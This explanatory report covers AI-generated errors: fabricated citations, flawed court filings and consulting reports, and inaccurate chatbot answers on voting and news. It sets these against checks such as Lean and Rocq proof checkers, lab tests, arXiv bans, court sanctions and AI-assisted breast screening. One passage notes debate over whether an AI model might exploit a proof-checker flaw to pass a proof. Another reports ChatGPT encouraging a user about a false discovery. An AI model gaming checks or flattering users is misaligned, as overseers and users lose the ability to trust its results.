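These studies appeared as late as November 2026 but describe papers written months earlier, so newer models may already be reducing the problem. Gubailovsky's report on the Stanford tests of known weaknesses states in its title that AI models no longer invent references. Models that search the web can also look up a real paper instead of inventing a plausible one. But Zhao and colleagues saw no levelling off in fabricated references in 2025, when such tools were already common. Search tools can also find references to non-existent papers that earlier models invented.

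### How much harm a false reference does

Editors and researchers disagree about whether a fabricated reference is reason enough to retract a paper. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that it always is, because a paper's authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), he thinks a correction is enough for one or two incidental ones and that many are honest mistakes. In his data, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references.

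The distinction makes sense for the paper's results, since removing a false reference from a general remark in the introduction changes nothing in an experiment. False references matter far more in a review article, whose conclusions rest on the works it cites, and review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers. In one 2025 review of surgical techniques for diverting urine, 18 of the 30 references that Topaz and colleagues checked did not exist. Resnik and Hosseini (2026) argue in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* that fabricated references can amount to misconduct when they serve as data in this way.

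Even an incidental fabrication is a warning sign, though. An author who didn't open one source may not have opened others, and the rejected manuscripts on arXiv suggest that fabricated references often occur with other faults.

The effect on patients is less certain. Columbia Nursing reports that some of the non-existent studies already appear in systematic reviews that inform medical care. In *Citation integrity in the AI era*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) warn that false citations could distort estimates of risk and treatment recommendations. Neither source identifies a recommendation that has changed because of a false citation.

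Citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't contain may do more damage than citing a fabricated one. Tay (*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, 2025) calls this citation unfaithfulness. If someone had cited Illingworth's study of poetry workshops for the 27% memory gain that Claude invented, the title, authors and identifier would have been correct, and the reference could have passed every tool in the table above.

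Zhao and colleagues believe that unfaithful citations are more common than fabricated ones, and Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased AI citations are the "bigger and more important problem". Neither gives a rate for AI-assisted papers. People made mistakes with references long before chatbots. Earlier reviews cited by Topaz and colleagues found errors of some kind in about a quarter of the references in medical journals, so a count of unfaithful citations would also need a baseline.

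Automatic tools for checking whether a cited paper supports a claim are still under development. Such a check is harder than looking up the paper's title, because the verifier has to find the relevant passage and understand it. A reader without access to the full text can compare the claim only with the abstract, which may not mention the point.

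## Proofs, programs and laboratory tests as checks

A fabricated reference can stay in print for years because nobody has to check a paper's references before others build on the paper. In parts of mathematics, software and biology, work does have to pass a test first, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing the author sounds. These tests stop many errors, but each checks only a narrow claim, and people can wrongly take a pass as confirming a broader one.

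### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if that step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms or previously accepted results.

Suppose someone assumes that 3^x = 5 and wants to prove that 3^(x+2) = 45. A rule about powers turns 3^(x+2) into 3^x × 3². Since 3^x is assumed to be 5, this equals 5 × 9 = 45. An author who claims that the answer is 51 cannot complete the last step, however well the explanation reads, because no rule turns 5 × 9 into 51.

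Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates while it writes a proof, because a proof checker rejects the invalid attempt and the model tries again. A model may fail hundreds of times before it succeeds, but the failures never reach anyone who might rely on them.

The kernel is close to an independent check, but it is still a program and could contain a flaw. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) notes that people now discuss whether an AI model might have exploited such a flaw to get a new proof accepted. A model that keeps trying until something passes is more likely to find a gap than a person who writes one proof. Keles adds that the tool comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs. It checks that a proof establishes exactly the statement people specified beforehand and uses only permitted axioms.

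### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

Proof checkers can also expose errors that human readers have missed for decades. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and simple groups are those that don't break down into smaller ones. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the finite ones. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that it was complete, but it had a gap that was not closed until a 1,221-page work appeared in 2004, according to Huxiu's *AI Completes the Largest Mathematical Proof in Human History* (2026).

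Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code. It exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions, but 34 were more serious. The largest concerned an intermediate result, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu reports that a key claim in Walter's 1986 argument for this theorem is false, and that the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample.

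The false claim had stood for 40 years, but the classification still holds. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, explains that its proof reaches the theorem by another route. The repair involved a new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops". Huxiu credits it to Axiom's AI system working with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon, and says that it builds on a theory Solomon published in 1976. Other mathematicians don't have to decide how far to trust the AI's contribution, because Lean's kernel checked every step of the finished proof.

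A model's own confidence matters just as little. Anthropic describes a mathematical result that Claude found as a by-product of a request about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Claude doubted the finding at first and reached the result only after some encouraging prompts. Encouragement is no evidence of a discovery, since ChatGPT also encouraged Allan Brooks for three weeks about a false one. Unlike Brooks, Claude and a member of Anthropic's staff produced a Lean proof of the result, and it passed comparator.

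Until recently, formal checking took too much work for most mathematics. Han (2026), in *AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code*, reports that 15 people needed six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups. A team led from Tsinghua University used AI to formalise that theorem and three others in about seven months. Han also suggests that small errors survive in print because expert readers tend to skip over a wrong symbol or correct it in their heads. A formal translation, by contrast, has to spell out every definition and condition.

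### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) shows how a valid proof can rest on a wrong formal statement, using an example from research by Cornish and colleagues. The researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately false claim, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The translator turned it into a Lean statement in which x had to be a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so 3^x can never be 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the Lean statement has a valid proof even though the original claim is false.

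All the specially trained translators in that research made silent changes of this kind, and those that were best at translating correct statements did worst. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Of the translated statements, Lean could process 89.5%, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If Lean could process all the faithful statements, about a third of those it processed meant something else. AI reviewers are only a partial remedy. In one study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty formal descriptions of what programs should do. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing the problem, but the figures come from other researchers.

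People can concentrate on the statement because they don't need to read the proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the desired properties and the processor's behaviour. A reviewer therefore has to read about one line for every 250 lines of proof. The 26,000 lines are still long and difficult to read, and a mistake in them could make the proofs worthless.

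Researchers can also test a formal description against the system it describes. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. The agents ran each translation on tens of thousands of inputs and compared the results with those of the real Python before they tried to prove anything. A second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions, about 16% of the program, had passed, and the project had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the reported bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

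Without such a comparison, a formally correct description can describe something else. Tolmach and Klaus mention a test in which researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a data store shared by several servers, implements a method called Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the general description from the original Raft paper. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

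### What a proof about software guarantees

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs about 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs to find failures. They turned these tests into formal statements, Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked them.

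EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the conditions. An entry point is a place where a test feeds data into a library. For one of the 239 entry points, the guarantee amounts to this:

*For every input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, provided that it runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory on a computer that behaves like the researchers' model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.*

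An assertion is a condition that the programmer writes into the code and that should always hold. Fuzz tests can't show that it holds for every input. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so even trillions of tests would cover almost none of them. OpenNET's *Anthropic Develops a Technique for Formal Verification of Existing Software* (2026) reports that the verification work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

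The guarantee doesn't cover whether the library gives the right answer. A program that ignored its input, printed "0" and stopped would satisfy it, and a library that turned every 3 April into 4 March could too. These are logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

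The guarantee also doesn't cover the library's other functions, programs with several threads, or machines that differ from the model. Keles points out that checking the compiled program means nobody has to trust the compiler, the software that translates source code into machine instructions. But most laptops and phones don't use RISC-V processors, so they run a different compiled program.

According to EconoTimes, the project took a few weeks. Experts had needed years to verify seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines. Comparing the two timings overstates the newer project's achievement, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification says, a much stronger result than showing that code doesn't crash.

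Keles therefore wants people to name the property they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". The case of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computer ran a program correctly, supports this advice. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify its core components. Cody Gunton describes known limitations of that verification and further gaps discovered later.

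### Why failed protein designs do little damage

No set of rules can yet prove that a newly designed protein will work, so somebody has to make and test it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported such tests. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind five target proteins. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose candidates, which the company Onava made and tested. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, according to Ifeng Tech's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Independently Design Protein Structures* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

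The 287 failures took time and money, but the test identified them and nobody has to build on them. An 89% failure rate would make a chatbot useless for most purposes, but here it mainly determines the number of tests needed per working design, which was about nine.

The number of errors that get through depends on how often the test passes a design that doesn't work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 designs bind and the test detects all of them. If it also passes 1% of the other 900, it accepts 9 designs that don't bind, which is about 8% of all accepted designs. If it passes 10%, it accepts 90 that don't bind, or about 47%.

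If false successes occur at random, repeating the test on the accepted designs would cut the 90 to about 9, but a protein that sticks to almost anything would pass again. The number of successes matters too. oaoage's *OpenAI Designs Proteins with GPT-6* (2026) lists 18 for the target IL-17A but only one for TrkA. A false-pass rate of 1% would produce about three false successes among the 287 failures, so a single success is much weaker evidence than 18.

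oaoage also stresses that binding is only one stage. Whether the proteins bind only to their targets, remain stable, have the desired biological effect and are safe are questions for later tests. Failures become more expensive at each stage, and in a clinical trial they can harm patients, so it is no longer enough to discard them afterwards.

A laboratory test also needs a definite question. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had searched DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. CNN reported in October that the new system's function was still unknown. Researchers must first work out what it might act on, whereas Onava knew which protein each of its designs was supposed to bind. The resemblance to CRISPR is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the system does anything similar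 or could serve as a tool.

### The Erdős announcement

A result can also be correct but not new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website listing the problems, corrected him. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Weil withdrew the announcement.

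Lean would not have caught this mistake, because the published solutions could all be valid. The false part of the announcement was that GPT-5 had produced them, and checking that takes a literature search or somebody who knows the literature well. The model was still useful, since it found papers that the maintainer of the list had missed. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* lists problems 728, 281 and 1196 among those that AI-assisted systems have since helped to solve.

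### Cost, delay and coverage

The table compares the four kinds of check, using the cases above.

| Check | Cost and delay | Coverage | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker (finite simple groups) | Dozens of AI agents for 24 days | Every step of the proof | Whether the formal statement says what people meant, and whether the result is new |
| Software proof (123 libraries) | A few weeks | Every input under 64 MB at 239 entry points | Wrong answers, other functions, and machines unlike the model |
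| Laboratory test (protein designs) | Making and testing about nine proteins per success | All 322 designs chosen for testing | Specificity, stability, biological effect and safety |
| Literature search (Erdős problems) | Little for an expert, who corrected the claim within days | Only the works that the searcher finds or knows | Whether the published solution is correct |

AI has greatly reduced the work needed for the two kinds of proof, but laboratories still have to make and test each protein. If models produce designs faster than laboratories can test them, researchers will have to choose which ones to test. The share of designs in use that have been tested will then fall unless researchers leave the untested ones unused.

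## Factual errors in everyday answers and office documents

Most claims in office documents and chatbot answers never go through anything like a proof checker or a laboratory test. Whether anyone finds an error depends on who reads the text, what they already know and whether they have a reason to check.

### A court filing

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, filed an emergency motion in the Prince Group's bankruptcy case. Opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek (2026). On 18 April Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, apologised to the judge and said the errors included AI hallucinations.

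The firm's safeguards were its policies and training requirements for using AI, and a second review of the document before filing. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, reports that the lawyers had not followed the policies and that the review also failed. Only the review was a check, because a policy has no effect on a document unless someone follows it.

The opposing lawyers could find the non-existent case by looking it up, and Sullivan & Cromwell could have done the same. But the opposing lawyers had a stronger motive to check, because every error they found weakened the motion they were fighting.

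The correction also reached the people who needed it. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that Dietderich's letter came with a list of the errors. Before he wrote it, the firm reviewed its other filings in the case and found no more hallucinations, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). Hoodline's *Wall Street Law Giant Eats Crow In Manhattan Court* (2026) reports that the firm also filed a corrected motion.

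But an opponent can't be relied on to catch every error. The motion asked for some relief *ex parte*, which means a judge can grant it before hearing the other side. In such cases the opponent's check may come too late. Opponents also have little reason to point out an error that helps them, and some cases have no opponent.

Mukunda mentions a database of similar incidents that grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Many involve small firms or people who represent themselves. Opponents and judges may also have become better at spotting these errors, so the growth doesn't measure how much more often lawyers make them.

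### Two public reports

In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on how companies use AI to serve their customers. It contained case studies that credited companies with AI agents they did not have. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* exposed these errors in June 2026.

GPTZero concluded that only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate. Another 28 had a wrong title, author or date but resembled a real source, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero's staff also examined whether the 33 traceable sources supported the claims in the report. A count of their verdicts gives this result:

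| GPTZero's verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Uncertain (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but an accurate citation did not guarantee an accurate claim. One source cited for a claim about AI agents was about human agents at the Dutch telecoms company KPN. Another was a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway that didn't mention AI. Checking only that the sources existed would have missed both problems.

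GPTZero sells the software it used to find these citations, so it gains from reporting many hallucinations. It counts a real source with a badly altered title as a hallucination, and it acknowledges that its tool wrongly flags some citations. GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the report, but it is inferring this from the errors. The Financial Times did verify the errors, however, and UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what the report said about them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*.

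Those four organisations knew whether the claims about them were true, but they had little reason to read a KPMG report on customer service. Most of the people who did read it didn't know whether the claims were true. Several trade publications and a major Czech newspaper covered the report and repeated some of its claims. ChatGPT and Gemini cited it too. KPMG dropped the report after the exposure, according to a headline collected by the AI Incident Database, but that doesn't correct the articles that had already repeated its claims.

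Reporters caught errors in a government report much faster. In May 2025 a US presidential commission called Make America Healthy Again published a report on children's health. TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI* describes some of its footnotes as "garbled or fabricated". Within a week, the news site NOTUS reported in *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* (2025) that seven of the cited studies did not exist. A researcher named as the author of one told NOTUS she had not written it. The White House described the problems as formatting issues and posted a corrected version.

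The error in the health report lasted a week and the other eight months, probably because the health report was politically controversial and journalists were already examining it closely. Both reports were public, so the number of possible readers doesn't explain the difference. The invented football match in the West Midlands Police report also came up quickly. MPs asked about it within six weeks, because the ban on Maccabi's fans had become a public dispute.

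### Answers to voters

A private AI answer usually has one reader, who asked because they didn't know. Researchers can measure how often such answers are wrong by asking about voting, because they can compare the answers with official rules.

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe a test of seven AI services before the US midterm elections in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or leave out a required step.

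Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven services supplied the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. A voter's risk therefore depends heavily on which service they use, and the overall figure is a poor guide to it.

Spanish speakers had more trouble getting answers and checking them. The services failed to answer 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. When a Spanish answer cited an official source, the link led to a page in Spanish only 15% of the time.

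The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 replies (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). In 48% of cases the chatbot did not name the voter's congressional district, and when it did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. Overall, about 41% of the guides named the right district and 11% named a wrong one.

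Anthropic told the newspaper it had tested its models and strengthened their safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to a partnership with Democracy Works, which supplies voting information, but Schaul and Duncan note that such efforts had not prevented significant errors. Microsoft said it was looking into the results. Google said its systems automatically compare the claims in AI Mode, its chat-style search, with trusted data.

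For one Maryland address, AI Mode still gave the wrong district and listed Steny Hoyer as a candidate there, although he had announced his retirement in January. Voters who follow Maryland politics closely would notice the mistake, but they have less need of a voter guide, so it is most likely to mislead the people who ask for one.

Missing information is even harder to notice, because nothing in the answer looks wrong. CyberScoop describes a study in which the error rates of two models fell to zero in follow-up tests in three states in 2026, but ChatGPT still gave incomplete lists of the candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026), Time magazine's report on an earlier study, says that nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated. A test that counts only false statements would miss many of these failures.

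### Errors that came from websites and polls

Some of the chatbots' mistakes came from their sources. Schaul and Duncan traced ChatGPT's wrong district for Burke County, Georgia, to a small website it had cited, which labels much of its content as AI-generated. A user who opened the link would have found the same error and might have taken it as confirmation. Kevin Cronin, who runs the site, was surprised that ChatGPT had used it. "I'm just a guy with a laptop," he said. He has corrected the page.

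False information from people has spread in the same way. A firm called Wedgewood Polls began publishing invented survey results in June 2026. According to *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026), well-known poll aggregators, including The New York Times, picked up the results, which then influenced AI answers about 15 election races. On 15 October, Wedgewood gave its raw data to another aggregator, FiftyPlusOne, which investigated the data and asked the firm to comment. Five days later, the firm admitted the fraud.

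FiftyPlusOne could expose the polls because it had the data behind the published percentages, which neither a chatbot nor its users had. Another aggregator corrected its averages for later visitors by removing 17 Wedgewood polls. But people who had asked a chatbot about a race in September would have had to ask again or hear the news to learn that the answer rested on invented data.

The Washington Post's test had a similar limit. Amazon stopped its assistant Alexa from producing voter guides after the newspaper contacted it, and OpenAI also appeared to change ChatGPT's replies. These changes protect people who ask later, but someone who had already received a wrong guide could still take it to the polling station.

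### Answers about the news

In the largest test of news answers, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged how AI assistants answered questions about current events. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) reported that 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. A more widely quoted figure, 45%, covers significant problems of any kind, including poor sourcing as well as factual errors. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

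Readers could catch some of these errors much more easily than others. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope months after his death, and Gemini misreported a law on disposable vapes, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. Many people would notice the first mistake without looking anything up, but few know the law on vapes.

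The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because AI assistants compete with them for audiences. But they also know the subject, and many could compare an answer with their own reporting, which ordinary users can't easily do. The study followed up an earlier one by the BBC. The full report by the EBU and BBC found improvements since then, though the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

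These figures are more than a year old and describe models that the companies have since replaced, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted them in July. The same article reports that 10% of respondents in an international survey now use chatbots for news, up from the 7% of online news consumers that the EBU cited in 2025. Even if the newer models make fewer errors, more people may see the ones that remain.

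### Who is placed to find the error

The table sets the cases side by side.

| Case | Who exposed the error | How long it stood | Who the correction reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | Opposing lawyers | At most nine days | The judge and the other side |
| Government health report | Reporters | A week | Readers of the new version |
| Invented polls | An aggregator with the raw data | About four months | Later users of the corrected averages |
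| KPMG report | A company that sells detection software | About eight months | People who saw the news coverage |
| Wrong district on a website | A newspaper | Unknown | Later visitors to the site |
| Private answer | The user, if anyone | Unknown | Usually only that user |

In these cases, errors came to light fastest when an outsider had both a reason and the means to check, as the opposing lawyers did. Most readers of the KPMG report could have looked up its sources but had no particular reason to. The companies it described knew enough to spot the errors, but they probably never saw the report.

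The comparison is biased because it includes only documents in which somebody found the error. GPTZero or the Financial Times might never check a similar report from a less famous firm, and its errors could go uncorrected indefinitely. Internal memos are even harder to compare because outsiders can't read them. The typical error in an office document may therefore last longer than any in the table.

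### What private errors leave behind

Nobody knows how many people act on wrong answers that chatbots give them in private. Tests measure how often the answers are wrong, and a company's logs record what its chatbot wrote, but neither shows what the user did next. Users discover some errors themselves, as when a voter arrives at the wrong polling station. A voter who misses a registration deadline because of a wrong answer will probably discover the error too late to register, and one who rejects a candidate over a policy the chatbot invented may never discover it.

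The number of people misled by wrong answers depends partly on how many users check them. At the October rate, 59 of 1,000 answers about voting could mislead someone. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. As a rough estimate, if a quarter of the 59 users did so and always found the mistake, 44 would still be misinformed. The real number could be lower, because people also hear about voting rules from officials, friends and the news. It could be higher if users click less often than they say, or if the linked page contains the same error.

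Many users do take precautions, though, as the survey by Kelley and colleagues showed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter named Taylor who asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups before a primary election and received voter guides she could read herself. Chatbots often make checking easier. Most of the guides in the Washington Post's test included a warning or a referral to official tools, although often below a long and partly wrong answer.

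The voting tests also concern questions where a mistake can make someone lose their vote, and many everyday questions matter far less. People without a chatbot might also get wrong answers, from a misinformed relative or the same faulty website. The tests show that wrong answers are common in some areas, but not that chatbots leave people worse informed than they would otherwise be.

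## Institutional arrangements that add a check

Readers often skip checks because checking takes their own time and mostly protects other people. Institutions can get checks done by punishing authors who don't check or by assigning someone to do it. How much this helps depends on how much gets checked, what share of errors the checks catch, how independent the checks are, and whether corrections reach people who have already relied on the errors.

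### Bans and submission limits at arXiv

The preprint server arXiv holds authors responsible for everything in their papers, however they produced it. In May 2026, according to 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Such evidence includes hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an instruction to fill a table with the real numbers. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv looks for these violations with a detection algorithm and accepts complaints from readers. After the ban, some authors may submit only work that has been peer-reviewed, typically until they have submitted three such papers.

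The high standard of proof protects careful authors, which matters because programs that look for fabricated references wrongly flag many correct ones. But it also limits what the rule covers, because a wrong number, or a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain, rarely proves that nobody checked a model's output.

Whether a ban deters careless authors depends on their chance of being caught. Suppose that one in 50 unchecked papers contains a fabricated reference and that arXiv notices one in ten of these. An author who never checks and posts four papers a year would be banned about once every 125 years. If arXiv noticed nine in ten, the rate would rise to about once every 14 years. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

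A ban doesn't correct the paper either. arXiv can withdraw a paper or add a note to its listing, but people who have already copied a false reference may never see the note.

The growing number of papers makes checking harder. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 40% a year over that period, compared with less than 10% a year over the previous eight years. Those from September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

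The limit has had no obvious effect so far. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, and it might have risen more without the limit. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every author. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting.

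Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the amount of science on arXiv depend on how much time its volunteer moderators have. The objection has some merit, because the limit holds back careful papers as well as careless ones, and rejected submissions count towards it.

### Conferences and journals

An institution can also rely on checks done by others. The Decoder reports that arXiv's computer science section now requires proof that review articles and position papers have been accepted elsewhere before it takes them. This spares the moderators some work, but Zhao and colleagues found that peer review removes few fabricated references.

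For 2027, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, will let authors submit at most one paper on which no author is a qualified reviewer. About 20% of the submissions for 2026 had no such author. The rule should keep the number of papers closer to the number of reviewers, but it can't ensure that the reviewers read carefully. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews in full. Counting these as human checks would overstate how much checking humans did, and an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as an AI author.

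The timing of a check determines how far an error can spread. The organisers of ACL 2026 found fabricated references during final checks, when they could still ask the authors to remove them. Journals that find a false reference after publication have to correct or retract the paper, and the Lancet audit found that they had rarely done so.

### Signatures and sanctions in court

US federal courts make whoever signs a filing responsible for checking it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a signature certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. Bankruptcy courts, where Sullivan & Cromwell filed its faulty motion, have a similar rule. Judges can sanction lawyers who break either rule.

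In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr, of the federal court in northern Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify that a person would check any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. This is more useful than a general promise to be careful because it specifies sources that could reveal errors in the text.

A certificate only states that somebody has checked the filing. In principle every filing is covered, but the court usually learns whether the statement is true only when an opponent or a judge looks up the cases. Lawyers are using AI more, so the growing number of known incidents doesn't show that sanctions fail.

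Courts can at least use sanctions to get corrections to the right people. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting invented cases and ordered them to write to every judge they had falsely named as the author of an opinion.

### Second readers in breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, so that one may see a cancer the other has missed. A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women tested whether AI could take over part of this work. The AI rated the risk of cancer in each examination and marked suspicious areas. Most examinations then had one radiologist reading them, and those with the highest risk had two.

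Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that using AI reduced the reading workload by 44%.

The trial could measure what the readers missed because some cancers were diagnosed between screenings. These diagnoses are an independent check, since they don't depend on the AI's or the radiologists' assessments. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

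The detection rates make the benefit look larger than this. Going by the published percentages, screening without AI found about 282 cancers for every 100 that appeared between screenings. In an AI group of the same size, screening would have found about 363, and 88 would have appeared between screenings. Screening with AI therefore found about 81 more cancers but prevented only 12 from appearing before the next screening. Finding the other 69 or so early may save lives, but some of them might never have caused harm.

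The trial still provides much stronger evidence than exists for most arrangements, because it compared two ways of checking on a large scale and followed the women afterwards. The AI had one narrow task, and the correct answer often became known later, but neither is usually true when checking a report or a legal brief.

| Arrangement | Coverage | Catch rate | Independence | Who gets the correction |
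|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv's ban | Papers flagged by the algorithm or by readers | Unknown | High for whether a reference exists | Readers of the paper's listing |
| Peer review at ICLR | All papers sent to review | Unknown for factual errors | Lower where AI writes the review | Authors, before publication |
| Signature rules in court | Filings that an opponent or judge examines | Unknown | High when somebody looks up the cases | The judge and both sides |
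| Breast screening with AI | Every woman screened | 80.5% of cancers | Partial, since radiologists see the AI's marks | The woman and her doctors |

### When output grows faster than checking

If people produce N outputs with an error rate e, coverage v and catch rate d, then

escaped errors = N × e × (1 − vd).

Better models lower the error rate (e), but they also make it easier to produce more output (N). If output triples and the error rate halves, escaped errors rise by half at the same coverage and catch rate. For example, 1,000 documents with an error rate of 10%, a coverage of 0.9 and a catch rate of 0.6 leave 46 escaped errors. With 3,000 documents and an error rate of 5%, 69 escape. If the reviewers can't check more documents than before, coverage falls to 0.3 and 123 escape.

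The share of documents with an escaped error still falls, from 4.6% to 2.3% or 4.1%, so someone who reads one document at random is less likely to get one with an error. But a library or code base that keeps all the documents collects more errors.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

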